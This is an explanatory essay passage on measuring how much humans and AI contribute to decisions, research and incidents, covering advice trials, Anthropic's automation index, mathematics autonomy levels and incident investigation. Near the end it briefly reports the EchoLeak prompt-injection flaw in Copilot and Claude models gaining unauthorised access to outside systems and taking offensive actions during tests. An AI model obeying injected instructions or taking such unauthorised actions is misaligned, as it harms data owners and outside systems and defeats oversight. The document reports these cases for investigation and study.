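−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

The human share is 47%, although the engineer goes against only 10% of the AI's recommendations. If the engineer went against 1%, the share would be 8%.

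Douer and Meyer call this quantity causal responsibility, but it measures contribution, not accountability. It can't be calculated for the second engineer's 40-second approval of the payment change, because it is an average over many decisions. It also assumes that the person and the machine don't change over time, so it can't give a single figure for the share of a reviewer who slowly learns to trust the AI.

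More seriously, the formula can't distinguish influence from independent agreement. An engineer who never sees the recommendations, but whose decisions match 90% of them because the engineer and the AI are both good at spotting bad code, also gets 47%. An engineer who does the opposite of every recommendation gets 0%, because the recommendation still completely determines the action.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simulated weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not, while a person makes the final decision on each. If the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the human share falls below 20%, assuming the person uses the machine's information as well as possible. The share rises if the person and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently, because the person then has a reason to rely less on the machine.

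Douer and Meyer tested the predictions in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Sixty students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, and a machine advised them with a red or green light. The task was harder for half the students, and every student used both a weak and a strong machine.

| Student | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
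|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

Weak students paired with a strong machine contributed almost four times as much as the model predicted, and their extra input made their decisions worse than if they had followed the machine's light. A large human share is therefore not always a good sign.

The students also rated how much they had relied on the machine and how much it had contributed. On a common scale, the responsibility they felt was close to their measured share in all four situations. The weak students felt least responsible with the strong machine, and the strong students felt most responsible with the weak one. But further analysis suggests that these feelings depended more on how good the machine seemed than on what the students had contributed. Participants also tended to agree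 that another person using the machine "remains responsible" for the classification, with average ratings between 4.3 and 5.9 out of 7.

### Showing or withholding advice at random

Researchers can separate influence from agreement by withholding the advice in randomly chosen cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such trial of risk scores in a criminal court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether arrested people can go free on a signed promise to return or must first deposit cash bail. Court staff calculated risk scores and a recommendation for every case from the person's age and criminal history, but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even.

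Over 1,891 cases, the advice had little overall effect. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without it and 25.6% with it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the same decisions with the recommendations, and their counts give these rates:

| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge didn't see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
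|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

The advice seems to have made the judge more lenient in some cases and more severe in others, and these effects nearly cancelled out. Agreement with the recommendations rose from 70% to 76%, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Assuming that the judge followed the advice in all 76% of cases would greatly overestimate its influence. The judge's decisions did not become more accurate.

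This kind of trial can underestimate the effect if the advice in some cases changes how the judge thinks about other cases. After seeing many scores, a judge might give more weight to missed court dates even when no score is available. Randomly assigning whole groups of judges would avoid this but would require many more judges. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) checks which method trials have used, and whether they took steps to measure effects that change as people see more advice.

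Other evidence from courts points to a weak pull. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) concludes that AI advice has so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. In one laboratory study it reviews, people predicting whether defendants would reoffend changed their answer in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The contrast with the radiologists suggests that the pull depends heavily on the task and on how the advice is presented.

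Advice can also affect decisions when people don't follow it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of social workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In a trial with a sample of 4,681, the teams could consult an algorithm's risk score for some families, chosen at random, and did so in at least 73% of those decisions. The overall share of reports they investigated didn't change, and they didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. But hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores were available. The teams' notes suggest that the score led them to discuss other information, such as recent changes in a family. Measuring how often the teams agreed with the score would not have revealed this effect.

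In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) had admissions officers at a selective US university review 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two similarly accurate models. The models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet showing officers the more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Because every application had a score, the trial doesn't show what officers would have decided without one. Having any score at all might make them read every application more or less carefully.

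The pull was much clearer in a hiring trial (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*). An AI interviewed 1,108 candidates for technical jobs, and only some recruiters saw its reports. The AI had rated 23% of the candidates shortlisted without the reports as at least mid-level on every skill. Among those shortlisted with the reports, the share was 25 percentage points higher. The reports also seem to have improved the recruiters' choices, since 46% of the candidates they picked with the reports passed a final interview with a manager who hadn't seen them, compared with 29% of those picked without. Only 140 candidates reached the final interview, so the 95% interval for the improvement is wide, from about 1 to 34 points. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes the AI interviewer.

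In medicine, an AI that performs well alone has sometimes had little effect on physicians' performance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. That model is now old. A later trial found a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which notes that most randomised studies have used written cases or structured tasks instead of real-time consultations.

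### From a group to one refusal

Suppose a bank shows its loan officers an AI's advice for 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and withholds it for another 1,000. The officers refuse 30% of the first group and 22% of the second. One of the 300 people refused in the first group asks whether the AI was the reason. The relevant quantity is the probability of necessity, the chance that an outcome that occurred would not have occurred without a given cause.

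Because the groups were random, the officers would have refused about 220 people in the first group even without the advice. At most, all 220 are among the 300 they actually refused. That leaves at least 80 refusals that would not have happened without the advice:

probability of necessity ≥ (0.30 − 0.22) / 0.30 = 26.7%, or about 27%

With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval for this 8-point minimum difference is about 4 to 12 points, so the true minimum could be half as large.

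The probability can also be higher than the minimum, because the advice may have persuaded the officers to approve some applicants they would otherwise have refused. If there were 50 such applicants, only 170 of the 300 refusals would have happened anyway, and the advice caused the other 130, or 43%. The bank would still see refusal rates of 30% and 22%. In the most extreme case, all 220 applicants who would have been refused without the advice were approved with it, so the advice caused all 300 refusals and the probability is 100%.

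The minimum is the exact answer if the advice never turned a refusal into an approval, an assumption called monotonicity. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) proves that, under monotonicity and random assignment, the probability of necessity equals the fraction above, known as the excess risk ratio. It adds that people who use this ratio to attribute outcomes to causes rarely state either assumption. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the bounds to outcomes with several ordered levels, which could include a choice between no bail, a small bail and a large one.

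Monotonicity is hard to believe when an AI recommends approval for some people and refusal for others. In the Wisconsin trial, the overall rates of 25.2% and 25.6% imply only that at least 1.5% of the cash bail decisions made with advice depended on it. Splitting the cases by recommendation gives a much higher minimum. Where the advice was to require cash, at least (51.6 − 43.3) / 51.6, or 16%, of the cash bail decisions depended on seeing it. That is about 11% of all cash bail decisions made with advice. These minimums are uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 8.3-point difference is about 1 to 16 points.

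None of these figures can show which decisions depended on the advice, because the bank sees each applicant's result only with the advice or only without it. A probability of 27% could mean that 80 refusals depended entirely on the advice and 220 had nothing to do with it, but the bank couldn't tell from the trial which were which.

Other evidence about the case can help show whether the AI's advice led to a refusal. If the AI recommended approving the applicant, its advice is an unlikely reason for the refusal. The advice is a very likely reason if the officer wrote down "approve", read the advice and then chose "refuse". Recording first decisions would give a bank better evidence when somebody complains, but it may also change how its officers decide.

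### Cases and options that people never see

An AI can have a large influence before any person receives its advice. Suppose the bank's AI approves 900 of 1,000 applications by itself and sends the other 100 to officers with a recommendation. The officers reject 50 of those recommendations. Their 50% agreement rate makes them look very independent, but the AI's answer stands in 950 of the 1,000 cases.

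The AI may also choose which options a person sees. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, traditionally searched a database of over 180,000 CVs for candidates. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a newer process in which an algorithm first presents a slate of candidates. Recruiters can reject any of them, search for others or ignore the slate. A recruiter who picks two people from the slate may feel that the choice was entirely their own, and a switch rate would not reveal the algorithm's influence. But the recruiter can pick someone missing from the slate only by searching further. The algorithm also learns from how candidates respond when recruiters contact them, so it gets no such feedback about people the recruiters never find.

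In a second experiment, Aka and colleagues invited 25,536 randomly chosen applicants for one job to an AI interview before a recruiter saw their applications. About 75% of them (19,133) didn't complete it, so they had no AI rating. Recruiters could still shortlist these applicants but didn't consider them. Comparing the recruiters' choices with the AI's ratings would leave these applicants out. The experiment's results include the effect of recruiters not considering them, because it randomised the whole process. Shortlisted candidates from the AI process passed the final interview 20 percentage points more often than those from the ordinary process, but with a standard error of 11.8 points, the difference could be chance.

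A company can measure the effect of an algorithm's slate directly by adding a few randomly chosen candidates to it without telling the recruiters which ones they are. Suppose recruiters shortlist 20% of the algorithm's candidates, 15% of the random ones and almost nobody from outside the slate. Most of the algorithm's influence then comes from showing candidates to recruiters, and a little from picking better candidates.

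## Rating who led the work

Most of the work in a research project produces nothing to count and no first answer to compare with a final one. Choosing the next experiment, for example, may take a week and produce a single sentence. For such work, companies and researchers use ordered scales, on which a rater judges whether a person or the AI led, and contribution statements, in which the people involved describe who did what. Both methods can cover almost any kind of work, but the result depends on who does the rating.

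### Anthropic's automation index

The largest published rating of this kind is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude leads. It uses Epoch AI's scale, whose levels are AL0 (AI not used), AL1 (marginal), AL2 (assists), AL3 (collaborates), AL4 (leads) and AL5 (autonomous).

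Anthropic built the index in four steps:

1. In each week of July 2026, it sampled 20% of the relevant staff and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from records of their work.
2. It arranged the tasks in a hierarchy of 542 nodes, from broad areas of work down to narrow categories.
3. One Claude model, acting as a researcher, looked into how people carried out these tasks and how much of the work AI did.
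4. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge, used this evidence to assign the levels.

The categories need to be narrow because a broad task mixes several levels. Epoch AI criticises the standard US list of occupational tasks for entries such as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which is too broad to rate sensibly. Its own list has more than sixty tasks for AI research alone, and it split a task wherever AI could plausibly automate the parts at very different times. In the payment case, writing the first draft might be AL4, while the second engineer's approval, made without AI, would be AL0.

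By this method, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that none of the work had reached AL5 and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. So at least 64% was at AL3, the level just below leading.

Because so much work is rated AL3, just below the level that counts as led by Claude, a small change in the AI or the raters can have a large effect on the headline figure. If the judge moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4, the share led by Claude would rise from 26% to about 32%. For the same reason, the growth since February may look more sudden than it was. If Claude's part in most tasks grew slowly and steadily, and a quarter of them crossed from AL3 to AL4 in the summer, the index would stay near zero for months and then jump.

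The list of tasks can also affect the trend. It comes from July, so if Anthropic used it for the February figure too, it leaves out tasks that people did in February but had dropped by July. Epoch AI also warns that an AI may not need some human tasks. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings for each other, but AI systems might share results in some other way. Nobody would then automate the memo, so a fixed list would still count it as human work.

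### How often the raters agreed

Anthropic compared the judge's ratings with its staff's. They were identical 59% of the time and within one level of each other 97% of the time. Pairs of staff members gave the same rating only 35% of the time.

This doesn't show that Claude rates more accurately than people do. Suppose three engineers rate a task AL2, AL3 and AL4, and the judge rates it AL3. No two engineers agree, but the judge agrees with one of them and is within one level of all three. A judge that stays near the middle of a wide range of ratings will match individual engineers more often than the engineers match each other.

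That explanation doesn't quite account for the numbers. If each staff member had a 59% chance of choosing the judge's level, two of them would both choose it 0.59 × 0.59, or 35%, of the time. With 38% of staff ratings one level away from the judge's, agreement on other levels would add at least 7 points, so pairs of staff should have matched at least 42% of the time. The comparisons may have used small samples or different tasks, or Anthropic may have compared the judge with a combined staff rating.

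The 97% is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose staff put 10% of tasks at AL1, 25% at AL2, 40% at AL3 and 25% at AL4. A judge that rated every task AL3 without reading anything would be within one level 90% of the time, and would report that AI led none of the work. Claude's exact agreement of 59% is well above the 40% this judge would get, so its ratings are informative. But the claim that AI "leads" 26% of the work depends on telling two neighbouring levels apart, so an error of one level can change whether a task counts as led by AI.

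Errors at that boundary may not cancel out. Suppose the judge correctly gives AL4 to 80% of the tasks that Claude leads and wrongly gives it to 20% of the others. The correction used for detectors then gives a true share of (26 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 10%. The February figure is good evidence against an error that large, which would have produced a share of about 20% instead of less than 1%. The error rate may have risen since, because far more tasks may now be close to the boundary.

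Disagreement between raters is a more serious problem for a single piece of work. If two of Anthropic's staff match 35% of the time, a second rater would choose a different level from the first in about two cases out of three. One engineer's judgment that the AI led the payment change would therefore be weak evidence unless others had rated it independently.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scale, which combines planning and execution in one number. Anthropic's study of coding sessions measured them separately and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Raters could therefore disagree about whether people or Claude led these sessions, depending on whether they give more weight to planning or execution.

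Combining the two percentages also requires choosing how finely to count decisions. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, people would make 7 + 8 of the 50, or 30%. If the analysis grouped small steps together and counted only 10 execution decisions in the same session, people would make 7 + 2 of the 20, or 45%. Separate ratings for planning and execution would avoid this problem and give a reader more information.

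### When a model rates its own share

Claude did much of the work and also rated how much of it Claude had led. A separate model acts as the judge so that the researcher model doesn't grade its own report, but both are versions of Claude and may make the same mistakes. The judge also depends on the evidence the researcher model finds. Coding agents leave long, detailed logs, while two people who settle the direction of an experiment over lunch may leave no record. This could make the AI's part look larger than it was, even if neither model was biased in its own favour.

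Some of these problems are testable. Another company's model could judge the same evidence, or Anthropic could swap the labels "Claude" and "engineer" in a sample of records and check whether the ratings change accordingly. Neither test would reveal the lunch conversation, so someone would have to interview the people who did the work to learn about it.

Staff ratings are also an imperfect standard. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that its survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's objections included the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. It also cited its earlier research, which had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. High agreement between Claude and the staff could therefore mean that both overestimate Claude's part.

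Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access to internal systems and data, who would monitor figures such as the index.

### How much faster the work goes

Unlike the index, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI has sped up the company's research, regardless of who led it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

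METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is an index of benchmark results, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3.

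METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

These two estimates give a rough counterfactual contribution. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI's help, the pace would be 1.2, so about 40% of current progress depends on it. The same calculation gives 18% for a speedup of 1.3 and 53% for a speedup of 3. These figures exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

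This 40% can't be calculated from the 26% of work that Claude leads, or vice versa. If that 26% took no time and everything else went at the old pace, the work would take 74% as long, a speedup of only 1.35. A speedup of 2 would require AI to help with the rest as well, and METR's findings suggest that it does. As Globaia summarises them, the acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. That fits an index with most of the work at AL3. AI could also lead many tasks without speeding up research, if nobody would otherwise have done them.

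Outsiders can check little of this. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Levels for mathematics

Mathematicians need a second scale because an AI can prove an unimportant result entirely by itself. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes one axis for who did the mathematics and another for how significant the result is. The paper describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes a proof, then checks and revises it until the proof passes or the agent runs out of attempts.

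The autonomy axis has three levels. At H, people produced the core mathematics and the AI's part was minor. At C, both contributed something essential. At A, the AI produced the core content without essential human intervention. The significance axis has five levels: 0 (suitable for a student exercise), 1 (minor novelty), 2 (publishable in a research journal), 3 (a major advance) and 4 (a landmark breakthrough). Only experts in the particular field can judge significance.

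Feng and colleagues rated their own results this way:

| Result | Who did what | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas for "eigenweights", constants in arithmetic geometry | People asked the questions and wrote the paper; Aletheia produced all the mathematics | A2 |
| Inequalities for independent sets in networks | For the harder result, Aletheia supplied the strategy and people worked out the proof | C2 |
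| A bound for an algorithm in decision theory | People wrote the paper; Aletheia improved one ingredient | H2 |
| Erdős problem 1051 | Aletheia solved it | A1 |
| A generalisation of problem 1051 | People and AI models extended the solution in turn | C2 |

Three broad levels should produce fewer disagreements than six, but raters can still disagree. The algorithm paper gets an H because the AI's part was small and Feng and colleagues think the human authors could have supplied it themselves. Yet several mathematicians had worked on that part, and Aletheia's argument gave a better bound than any other attempt, human or AI. A rater who took the human attempts as evidence of what people could do might choose C.

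The scale is also deliberately not a measure of counterfactual contribution. If a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI makes no mathematical contribution of its own, Feng and colleagues rate the result H, even if the research might never have happened without the AI. This rule is reasonable for deciding who did the mathematics, but it would be a bad way to estimate how much mathematics would be lost without the AI.

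A level describes one success and leaves out the failures around it. Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open, and returned 212 possible solutions. Human mathematicians could grade 200 of them definitively. They found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Some of the 13 were already in the literature. The A for problem 1051 fairly describes where the proof came from, but it doesn't reflect the human work of finding the good answers among the bad ones.

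Feng and colleagues therefore add an interaction card, a short table of what each party contributed, in order, with a link to the original prompts and outputs. The card for the independent-set paper has five entries:

1. The human authors ask about an inequality.
2. Gemini Deep Think returns a fully correct solution.
3. The authors ask for a harder extension.
4. Aletheia returns an outline with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas.
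5. The authors work out the details and find new, simpler proofs.

A reader who disagrees with the C can use the card to choose another level. A card would suit the payment change too. Its first entry would show that the request for retries didn't mention duplicate charges, a detail that no level on any of these scales would reveal. Feng and colleagues concede that their interactions were unusually clean and that a long, messy collaboration may not fit on a card. For results rated C or A, they suggest publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the essential new ideas.

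### The 3SUM proof and the Yang–Mills proof

Two results from October 2026 test these levels on much more important work. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could solve it in substantially fewer than n² steps for a list of n numbers. An internal Anthropic model found a proof refuting this assumption and a similar one about shortest paths. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof, lowering the exponent for 3SUM to 1.9992.

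The model's original proof would be an A if nobody gave the model essential help. The published version is harder to rate. Simplifying a proof could count as exposition, which didn't lower the eigenweights paper's rating from an A. Strengthening the theorem adds mathematics, and the paper is a C if that addition is essential to it. The two versions can have different ratings, just as Feng and colleagues gave problem 1051 an A and its generalisation a C. A single rating for "the 3SUM proof" would hide either the model's discovery or the authors' improvements.

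The significance axis fits this result less well because level 3 requires publication in one of the five leading general mathematics journals. The result is plainly a major advance, but it is in computer science.

The second result is OpenAI's AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also complained that the earlier human work the proof builds on had not received proper credit.

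The autonomy axis can't reflect that complaint because it compares the AI only with the people who took part in the project. A proof could deserve an A even if most of its ideas came from other people's decades-old papers. A human's proof could also rely on such papers, but its author would be expected to know and cite them. Feng and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce something from its training data without attribution, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". They searched Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it had copied known solutions to Erdős problems, but acknowledge that such a search can't rule out indirect copying during training. Someone who knows the literature therefore needs to check credit for earlier work separately.

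Ratings of mathematics may also be too generous to the AI. AI companies have an interest in exaggerating what their models did, and Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians now do too, because a result attributed to AI gets much more attention.

### Contribution statements

People who write ordinary reports and articles usually have the opposite incentive, since admitting AI use can reduce the credit they get. Many disclosure forms also require very little detail. He et al. mention a tool that drafts police reports with a language model and has officers tick a box to disclose AI use. A ticked box looks the same whether the AI corrected the spelling or wrote the whole account.

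Scientific journals have more detailed forms for human authors. By 2019, more than 120 used CRediT, a taxonomy of contributions that lets each author state their own. IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit does something similar for AI. Users answer questions about how much of the work came from AI, what kind of changes the AI made, whether a person asked for them, and whether a person reviewed the result. The toolkit then turns the answers into a short statement. For the payment change, the statement would be that AI contributed new content at a person's request and that a person reviewed it. This would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that the review took 40 seconds.

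The survey by He and colleagues suggests that such statements need several questions. The table shows what kind of credit the average ratings for a human colleague and for an AI correspond to.

| Partner's contribution | Credit for a colleague | Credit for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | Acknowledgement | None |
| Revises tone and style | Secondary author | Acknowledgement |
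| Narrows the scope | Secondary author | Acknowledgement |
| Adds new ideas | Secondary author | Secondary author |
| Turns notes into a coherent text | Equal author | Equal author |
| Writes the full text on request | Primary author | Primary author |

The AI usually got less credit than a human partner for the same contribution, though for new ideas and for turning notes into a text the difference could be due to chance. An AI that wrote a complete text without being asked got more credit than one that did so on request (2.48 against 1.85, on the scale from −3 to +3). For recommendations, being unprompted made no significant difference.

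The participants all worked at one technology company, had all used generative AI, and were rating imagined projects. The wording "you're writing" may also have led them to favour themselves. But the lower credit for AI matters to readers of contribution statements. If authors also give AI less credit than a person for the same contribution to their own work, "acknowledged for editing" may describe quite different amounts of editing, depending on whether the editor was a colleague or a chatbot.

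He and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Draxler and colleagues in which people wrote postcards with AI help. Participants were less likely to declare the AI's involvement than another person's, even though they didn't consider themselves the authors of the AI's text. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. In one of the studies, 61.5% of participants still thought disclosing AI involvement should be mandatory.

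### What people remember and what they admit

An honest author may still get the statement wrong. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people come up with ideas and develop them in writing, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants tried to recall which ideas and texts they had produced with AI. They were less accurate about work that had involved the AI, and least accurate when they had used it for only the idea or only the text.

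That mixture is typical of real collaboration. If the engineer in the payment case filled in a contribution statement a week later, the entry for the 30 edited lines would be the least reliable. Asking authors to describe the AI's part as they finish each stage would reduce the error, and a log would reduce it further.

Researchers disclose AI use in their papers too rarely for forgetting to explain it. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, examined about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found explicit disclosures in only 76 (0.1%). Word-frequency estimates of AI-assisted writing are more than a hundred times higher. For biomedical papers in 2024, they range from 12–16% in earlier studies to 52% of full papers by Holzwarth and colleagues' method. These estimates cover different papers from the disclosure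 count, and some journals don't require authors to disclose language polishing, so not every author who disclosed nothing broke a rule.

Anonymous surveys get more admissions, but still too few. Of the ICML reviewers surveyed, 22.5% admitted breaking the AI ban, less than half the share that the detector's results suggest. Detector errors could explain some of that gap, as could reviewers who didn't count polishing text with AI as using it.

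## Investigating an incident in which people and AI both took part

People often forget or hide how much an AI did, and they have more reason to hide it after something has gone wrong. An investigator therefore works mainly from records, in five steps:

1. Preserve the logs and the exact version of the model.
2. Build a timeline.
3. Mark each point where a person or the AI could have changed the outcome.
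4. Test these candidates, by rerunning the work where possible.
5. Report how much each one contributed, and how uncertain the figures are.

The first step can't wait, because logs expire and developers withdraw old models.

### Which records to preserve

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the records that investigators need into three groups. The last column shows how these groups apply to the payment case.

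| Records | Examples | What they could show about the double charges |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, files and webpages the model received, its written reasoning, its actions, timestamps | Whether anything the agent received mentioned duplicate charges |
| System documentation and access | Model version, temperature, random seed, change logs, access to the model itself | Whether a recent update made the error more common |
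| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, error messages, the tool's state before and after | Whether the agent could run the tests and see the results |

Many of these records are private. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the incident report include redacted logs and that the companies that develop and deploy the agent keep complete ones for investigators who ask.

An investigation depends heavily on how long the developer keeps inputs and outputs. In 2025, Anthropic stored them for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days is enough if a customer complains on Wednesday about a charge from Monday, but not if an accountant discovers the double charges at the end of the quarter. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases.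 Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

Ezell and colleagues investigated EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have exposed confidential data, without these records. They could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken malicious instructions for the user's own or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway.

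### The timeline and the points where it could have changed

Once the records are secured, the investigator can put the events of the payment case in order. The times, like the rest of the case, are invented.

| Time | Event | What could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:02 | The first engineer asks for retries | Mentioning duplicate charges |
| 10:06 | The agent writes the faulty line | Writing a retry that can't charge twice |
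| 10:06–11:15 | The first engineer edits the draft | Noticing the line |
| 11:20 | The automated tests pass | Including a test for duplicates |
| 11:31 | The second engineer approves after 40 seconds | Reviewing the code carefully |
| Wednesday 14:00 | The shop turns off retries, almost five hours after the first complaint | Reacting sooner |

The entries come from several systems whose clocks may differ by a minute or two, so two events from different systems could appear in the wrong order. The 40 seconds wouldn't be affected, because the review system recorded both the start and the end.

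The earlier Shapley calculation included only the instruction, the agent's error and the review. The timeline adds three candidates: the first engineer's editing, the missing test and the slow reaction. A faster reaction would have limited the damage, though it couldn't have prevented the first double charge. If 60 customers paid twice, 48 of them after the first complaint, an immediate reaction would have spared up to 80% of the 60.

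The investigator also needs to ask why the agent wrote the faulty line. Ezell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cause. System factors stay the same from one job to the next, such as the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information specific to the job. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the job, though the term doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

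A cognitive error can occur at four stages, and the faulty line could have come from any of them:

- **Observation:** the agent never opened the file that explains how the shop numbers its charges.
- **Understanding:** it opened the file but misinterpreted it.
- **Decision-making:** its reasoning mentioned a safe way and a simple way to retry, and settled on the simple one.
- **Action execution:** it planned to reuse the charge number, then wrote a line that didn't.

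An observation error might call for better access to the project's documentation, while an execution error might call for more tests. The agent's written reasoning can help investigators tell the two errors apart, but Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

### Real review and nominal review

This framework covers the agent, so the investigator has to examine the human review separately. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* points out that shared control is complicated in practice, although the phrase "human in the loop" suggests that a person can always overrule the machine. A review is nominal if somebody formally approves the work but has little chance of stopping a mistake. Four kinds of evidence help to identify a nominal review.

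| Evidence | Question | Payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Was it long enough to read the work? | 200 lines in 40 seconds, or five lines a second |
| Information shown | Could the reviewer see what mattered? | The code, but not the instruction or which lines the agent wrote |
| Authority to refuse | Would a refusal have stopped the change? | Yes, under the shop's written rules |
| Past refusals | How often did the reviewer object? | 2 of the last 200 changes |

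Each of these can mislead. If the second engineer had sat beside the first one all morning, 40 seconds might have been enough. The written rules mean little if a manager merged both refused changes anyway.

A refusal rate of 1% could mean that the reviewer approves almost everything, faulty or not, or that the shop's engineers rarely make mistakes. To tell which, the investigator needs to know how many of the 200 changes were faulty. Suppose both refused changes were faulty, and ten approved ones later turned out to have faults that a careful reader would have found. The reviewer then caught 2 of 12 faulty changes, or 17%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 45%.

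An experiment can test the review conditions rather than the individual reviewer. In the earlier example, 14 of 20 other engineers missed the faulty line when they had 40 seconds. The other six caught it, so even a review that short has some value. The share who catch it in everyday work may be lower, because people tend to look harder when they know they are in an experiment.

### The moral crumple zone

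*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analysed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a complex system absorbs the blame when it fails. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, writes that this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

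The second engineer could easily end up in this position, because their name is on the approval. Suppose the shop had sent the engineer 30 changes in the last 20 minutes before a release, an average of 40 seconds for each. Blaming the engineer for carelessness would leave the schedule unchanged, and the next reviewer would probably miss the next fault. If the engineer had the whole afternoon free and still spent only 40 seconds on each change, the criticism would be fair.

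In the experiment, only 3 of the 20 engineers missed the line when they had twenty minutes. If most competent people fail under the same conditions and succeed under better ones, the investigator should look at who set the conditions.

The opposite error is to blame the AI for an organisation's choices. If the shop said only that its coding agent had malfunctioned, it would leave out its own decisions to let an agent write payment code, go without a test for duplicate charges and accept very short reviews. Changing those decisions would protect the next customer, while switching to another model might not.

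### Testing the candidates and reporting the result

The reruns described earlier can test most of the candidates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such rerun. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Their instructions had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real and ran the model again. Anthropic reports that the model still took offensive actions, so the misleading instructions can't fully explain its behaviour in that case.

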